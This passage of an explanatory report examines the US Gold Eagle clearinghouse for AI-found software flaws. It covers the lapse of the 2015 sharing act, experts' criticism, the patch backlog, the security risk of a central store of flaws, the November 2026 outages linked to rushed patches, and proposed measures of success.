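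A longer renewal may be easier next year under a Democratic Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to succeed Paul as chair. Hassan has co-sponsored a bill to renew the act for ten years without changes.

### What would still work after a lapse

Large companies' reports depend more on the 2015 sharing act than the clearinghouse itself does, although the senior official said in July that Gold Eagle depended on the act. If the act expired, the executive order would remain in force, CISA could still operate its software, and researchers could still report flaws. CERT/CC had coordinated disclosures for 27 years before Congress passed the act.

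Companies can still share information if the law lapses, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* explained in 2025, but they lose protections for what they share from then on. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) lists the lost protections, which cover liability, antitrust, public records and regulators' use of the information. A bank's lawyers might then stop its security team from sending hundreds of findings at once, while a student reporting one flaw might not notice a difference.

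Reports made before the act lapses stay protected. Suppose the bank reports the flaw in picread on 4 December and the act expires a week later. That report keeps its protection, but a new crash file that the bank sends on 14 December would not be protected. The coordinator might still be able to use everything it already had, but struggle to get more help from the bank while the maintainers were testing the patch.

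Data Protection Report found that companies continued to share information during the law's first lapse but had to reassess the risks. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share information or from sharing more. Such reluctance would hurt Gold Eagle more than an established group because Gold Eagle needs new participants.

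The Congressional Research Service warned of a more serious outcome, that companies might stop exchanging threat information and the market for cybersecurity services might collapse. The six-week lapse in 2025 did not cause this, but it was short, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the law. A lapse that companies don't expect to end could have a greater effect.

If the law expired, companies would have some substitutes for its protections. Before 2015 they relied on data-sharing agreements and on guidance in which the Justice Department said it would not prosecute them for sharing information about cyber threats. According to the think tank FDD (2025), this left too much to prosecutors' discretion. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that the terms of participation in Gold Eagle could offer some protection. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, so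 it could not stop a customer from suing or exempt competitors from antitrust law.

K&L Gates also recommends looking at the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which has its own safeguards against public disclosure and regulatory use. These apply only to submissions the government has validated as critical infrastructure information. The programme could suit a water utility reporting a weakness in its control room. It would be less useful to an AI company reporting thousands of flaws in open-source libraries, because the company would have to show that each one concerned critical infrastructure.

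## Results and criticism from launch to December 2026

At the launch in July, the White House said that participants had built a system to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". Nearly five months later, the government appears to have published no count of the reports Gold Eagle has received, the flaws it has confirmed or the patches that followed, so outsiders have no figures to check this claim against. The government has not publicly credited the programme with fixing any particular flaw, and no dedicated budget or congressional hearing on it has come to light.

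The fact sheet CISA released on 14 August, which Jamison covered, is the last known official statement about Gold Eagle. It describes what the software is for and gives no results.

Some of Gold Eagle's work may not be public yet. A flaw that reached it in September could still be under embargo in December, especially if many companies have to fix it. But Gold Eagle could still publish totals during an embargo, as Anthropic does on its dashboard. Most of the published criticism dates from July and August, so it consists of predictions about a new programme, and there is little evidence yet to test them.

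### Scanning and validation

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security doubts that Gold Eagle can do much to stop duplicate scanning. She writes that it "cannot deconflict the world", because an agreement about who scans what binds only the people who join it. Gold Eagle might persuade two AI companies not to examine picread in the same week, but a student with a downloadable model will examine it anyway and write straight to the volunteers. Moussouris does expect participants to save some computing power.

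Avoiding duplicate scans probably saves little. Scanning has become cheap, and a second model may find flaws that the first one missed. The people who check reports are much scarcer than computing power, so catching duplicate reports matters more.

Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that experts were also highly sceptical about validation. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs Athena, called the worry about false reports "probably a bit outdated". He and others said companies using Mythos and similar models had become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. Anthropic's figures partly support this, since 94% of the candidate flaws that people had checked by November were real.

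But those candidates came from some of the best models available, and in May Claude overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws. Reports from people with weaker models or less practice are likely to be worse. Picread's volunteers can't tell from an emailed report how carefully the sender checked it, so they would still benefit if someone else checked the reports. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could provide "real value" by validating reports and removing duplicates before maintainers see them, if the government runs it well.

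### Ranking flaws and warning operators

The experts most supported the idea of Gold Eagle telling people which patches matter and what to do about them. The government knows things that software makers don't, such as which systems foreign intelligence services want to sabotage and which industries criminal gangs have started to attack. If it learned that a gang was targeting water utilities, it could ask the maker of the control-room screens to fix the picread flaw first. It could then tell the utilities to install the update or, if they couldn't, to stop loading pictures from outside. Lorenc called this kind of advice "a really important role for the government".

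Defenders need help choosing which flaws to fix first because attackers use very few of those that become public. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The true share is higher because some attacks go unnoticed and some of the flaws will be exploited later. Even if it were five times the known share, a hospital that could pick out the right flaws would have 93% fewer to treat as urgent.

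Moussouris's objection that no single order of patching suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency still applies, but it is a better argument against one national list than against warnings. A warning can include the facts every operator needs, such as whether attacks have begun, and each operator can then decide how soon to act.

The clearinghouse could also spread fixes that already exist. Suppose the scan viewer's maker repairs an old version of picread that the volunteers no longer support. Other companies may be using that version without knowing about the repair. Cybersecurity Dive suggests that Gold Eagle could tell them, which would take far less work than writing a new patch.

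It is not publicly known whether Gold Eagle has issued any such warnings. CISA may have sent some through its usual channels without mentioning the programme.

### Patching and the backlog

Hsiao (2026), in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, reported that analysts were already more concerned about whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed than whether it could find more. Moussouris made the same point using Anthropic's May figures. From May to November, the share of Anthropic's reports with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460.

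Patches also arrive too slowly. The security company Mandiant estimated in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nick Reese, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, told the publication that patching had to "speed way up".

An invented example shows why faster sorting may not help much with this. Suppose Gold Eagle receives 1,000 reports a week. Its software removes 40% as duplicates and rejects 20% of the rest as invalid, leaving 480 real flaws. An analyst has to assess each one before the maker of the affected software hears about it, and the analysts can clear 300 a week. They fall behind by 180 a week, so after 13 weeks 2,340 flaws are waiting. If the analysts take them in order, a flaw that arrives then will wait nearly eight weeks.

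More analysts, or better AI, could get rid of that queue. But suppose the makers can fix only 200 flaws a week between them. After 13 weeks:

| | Analysts clear 300 a week | Analysts clear all 480 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an analyst | 2,340 | 0 |
| Waiting for the maker's fix | 1,300 | 3,640 |
| Total without a patch | 3,640 | 3,640 |

The faster analysts have moved the queue from the clearinghouse to the software makers without changing the number of unpatched flaws. Helping the makers fix another 100 flaws a week would reduce that number by 1,300, with or without the faster analysts.

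Sorting still has two benefits that the table doesn't show. Without it, the makers would also receive the 520 of each week's 1,000 reports that are duplicates or invalid. Reading those at half an hour each would take 260 hours, some of which could go into patches instead. Sorting also lets makers fix the worst flaws first. If 50 of the 480 remaining flaws could shut down a hospital or a water plant, the makers could easily fix all 50 every week, provided someone identifies them.

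Gold Eagle could do a lot of good without clearing the backlog, but it could reduce the backlog substantially only by helping people write patches. The engineers whom officials mentioned at the launch may be doing this, but the government does not appear to have announced any of their fixes.

Moussouris also wants the government to change incentives, because she thinks voluntary investment has clearly fallen short. She suggests that the government fund open-source maintainers, consider making commercial software companies liable for flaws, and require companies that sell closed software to spend part of their profits on the open-source libraries they use. The liability rules and the compulsory spending would probably need new laws, so Gold Eagle could not introduce them itself.

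### Too few analysts, and perhaps too few reports

Moussouris warned in August that reports could wait weeks or months for a CERT/CC analyst, which is plausible. Waits in the invented example reach that length in only one quarter, although the real numbers could be better or worse.

CISA has since taken over its own disclosure cases on VINCE-NT, which may have relieved CERT/CC of some work. But CISA is short of people too, and its vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, was leaving after nearly six years, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026). One departure may not slow the work, but Cerkovnik had helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws as their number rose sharply.

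Lorenc expects most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first. He told Cybersecurity Dive that Gold Eagle is "a place you go when you know something needs national coordination". If he is right, CERT/CC's analysts would see only a small fraction of all flaws. That might be for the best, because Gold Eagle would gain little from a copy of every flaw Microsoft fixes in its own products. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 of them in November alone, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security company Qualys.

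Moussouris advises Gold Eagle to expand deliberately and not "boil the ocean", because one organisation can handle far less than all the software that critical infrastructure uses. She suggests that organisations practise on flaws that are already public before they handle new ones. Gold Eagle could, for instance, begin with a few dozen libraries that are common in hospitals and water plants, and learn how long it takes to find every product that contains them.

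The programme could also receive too few of the reports it needs. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that participation could be one of its biggest challenges. A company may hesitate to tell the government about an unfixed flaw, and Barney saw little detail about how the government would protect companies that did report one. The 2015 sharing act provides some protection, but it was due to expire on 11 December. Barney wants stronger legal protection for companies that report their own problems.

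If companies share little, Gold Eagle might receive thousands of reports on open-source code, which the private programmes already cover, but few on the closed software in medical devices and control rooms, where it could add the most.

### A central store of unpatched flaws

A clearinghouse has to keep details of unfixed flaws, and an attacker who broke into it could use them all. Moussouris asked Cybersecurity Dive why anyone would attack more than a thousand projects and companies one by one if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". A slow clearinghouse is a better target than a fast one because it holds more unfixed flaws at once. In the invented example, 2,340 confirmed flaws are in the analysts' queue after 13 weeks, and the makers of the affected software haven't heard about any of them.

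This risk predates Gold Eagle. CERT/CC has held secret reports since 1988, and Anthropic and Chainguard each hold thousands of findings, so a company that bypasses Gold Eagle still has to trust the security of somebody's computers. But a store that combined many companies' findings, perhaps ranked by potential harm, would be more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than any one of those collections.

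Moussouris notes that access keys for CISA's Amazon Web Services accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. She cites the case to show what happens when an organisation has no clear procedure for passing on a warning, but it also gives reason to ask how CISA protects VINCE-NT. Other agencies are also vulnerable. In November an attacker breached an unclassified system at the CIA.

Moussouris recommends that organisations check every request for access, even from inside their own network, strictly limit who can see what, and plan for a break-in. Gold Eagle could also store less. For example, once picread's volunteers have confirmed the flaw, the clearinghouse could delete the working exploit and keep only what it needs to recognise duplicates and warn product makers. The government has not said which of these precautions it takes.

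### The case for leaving disclosure to others

Some critics think the government should not have built a new clearinghouse. "There's no need for the government to step in here," Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor told Cybersecurity Dive, adding that the private sector was doing a great job. Noah Ringler, who led AI policy work at the Department of Homeland Security, could not see why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could put more resources into existing ones. Both still saw a role for the government, and Stamos preferred that it rebuild CISA.

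Decentralised disclosure has advantages. Someone who finds a flaw in picread can report it directly to the volunteers who can fix it, without waiting for an analyst. No single break-in exposes everybody's reports, and researchers can switch to another coordinator if one is slow or loses their trust. An additional clearinghouse may also cause the duplication it is supposed to prevent. Moussouris finds that Gold Eagle partly overlaps with each of the three private programmes, Akrites, Athena and Lightwell. If a bank reports a flaw in picread to both Athena and Gold Eagle, the volunteers could receive the same report twice.

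But the private programmes concentrate on open-source software and on organisations that join or pay. None has the government's intelligence about attackers or a duty to seek out small utilities that don't know the programmes exist. Bob Costello, formerly of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that he hopes Gold Eagle can "level the playing field" for these utilities.

Lorenc, who runs one of the overlapping programmes, hopes they can work together. He told Cybersecurity Dive that for every flaw there would be "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". The programmes do not appear to have published one, but it could send a flaw in a single company's product to that company, a flaw in an open-source library to its maintainers or Akrites, and a flaw that affects several makers of industrial equipment to Gold Eagle. This would involve the government where it is most useful and keep many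 reports out of its store.

### The November outages

In November 2026 a series of outages drew attention to the opposite danger, patching too quickly. On 11 November a global failure at Microsoft disrupted email and other workplace tools. Further problems followed at JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration, where a communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

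The Associated Press did see an indirect connection with AI. AI tools find more flaws, organisations rush to patch them before attackers exploit them, and the hurried patches can cause failures. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, which sells automated attack testing, told Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without the full set of tests, and change parts that everything else depends on. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that AI was helping companies find ten times as many flaws, and that some patches cause problems when companies install so many.

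How far this explains the November outages is less certain:

- **The NSA and the banks.** Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays reports that both blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. This account is second-hand.
- **The outages as a group.** Experts and US officials told Reuters that rapid patching was probably a major factor, but the causes remained unclear. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that there was no indication so far that the outages were related.

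None of the faulty updates is known to have come through Gold Eagle, but the outages are relevant because the programme aims to get patches installed sooner. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports that former security officials and others see a greater risk of downtime when people feel pressure to fix flaws quickly and are not careful. If Gold Eagle persuaded every hospital to install the picread update on the same day, and the update crashed the scan viewer, they would all lose access to their scans at once.

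Waiting is also dangerous, because an attacker can use AI to turn a published fix into an exploit. A sensible compromise would be for hospitals to block outside images at once, test the update on a few machines for several days and then install it everywhere. Gold Eagle could help by collecting reports of failed updates from the first users and warning the rest. These warnings would be especially useful to the water utility, which has no spare control room to test on.

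Banks were already under pressure over both patches and outages. A source at one major bank told Reuters that it was rushing to install recent patches, and another source said the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had asked lenders about the effects of the outages. That office, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury, the department responsible for Gold Eagle. The Treasury therefore has to consider both the risk of attacks and the damage that hasty repairs can do.

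It is unclear whether the outages led to the departure of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, that month. *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) relied on unnamed sources for the claim in its headline. *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reported that Cairncross had lost favour while clashing with other officials over AI security. Both accounts could be true, and neither shows how well Gold Eagle was working.

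### How to measure success

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive in August, "Establish a baseline now, or nobody will ever know if this helped." She recommends measuring the share of flaws fixed, the time to patch and how often flaws come back, before and after a programme starts. The most useful measures for Gold Eagle would cover each stage from the first report of a flaw to the installation of the patch on the operator's machine.

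Any measure of the time from report to patch must include flaws that are still open. If makers patch two of ten flaws after ten days and leave the other eight open for more than 90 days, the average for the patched flaws is ten days, but only 20% of all the flaws were patched within 90 days. The second figure is less misleading because it gets worse as the backlog grows.

Gold Eagle should measure the share of duplicate reports it removes before a maintainer sees them. In the invented example, a perfect system would remove 400 duplicates from every 1,000 reports. Gold Eagle should also count the reports it wrongly merges, because a distinct flaw closed as a duplicate may never get a patch. Maintainers could help by recording how many duplicates still reach them.

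**The share of operators that have patched** is the measure closest to what the public needs from the programme, and the hardest to obtain. An internet scan can show which version of a program a public server runs, but it can't reach the screens inside the water plant. Gold Eagle would need to know which utilities have those screens and ask at least a sample of them whether they have patched, perhaps 30 and 90 days after the update. It should separately count utilities that have only blocked outside images, since they still have the flaw.

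After November, it would make sense to count how many patches operators had to remove because they broke something. Without this count, a programme could improve its speed by skipping tests.

A fair test of Gold Eagle's speed would compare it with similar cases. Gold Eagle is meant for difficult flaws that affect many makers, and these take longer to fix than a flaw in one product. It could therefore look slow next to an ordinary maker and still be faster than earlier coordination. VINCE holds disclosure cases going back to 2020, so officials could compare Gold Eagle's cases with older ones that involved about as many companies. Even then, better AI models would account for some of the difference.

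CISA probably has some of the data already, since VINCE-NT gives the agency's disclosure team more detailed statistics on cases, as French and Poireault both reported in September. But when CISA released a plan that month to improve the quality of CVE records, experts objected that it had not published the baseline measurements, according to Starks (2026) in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*.
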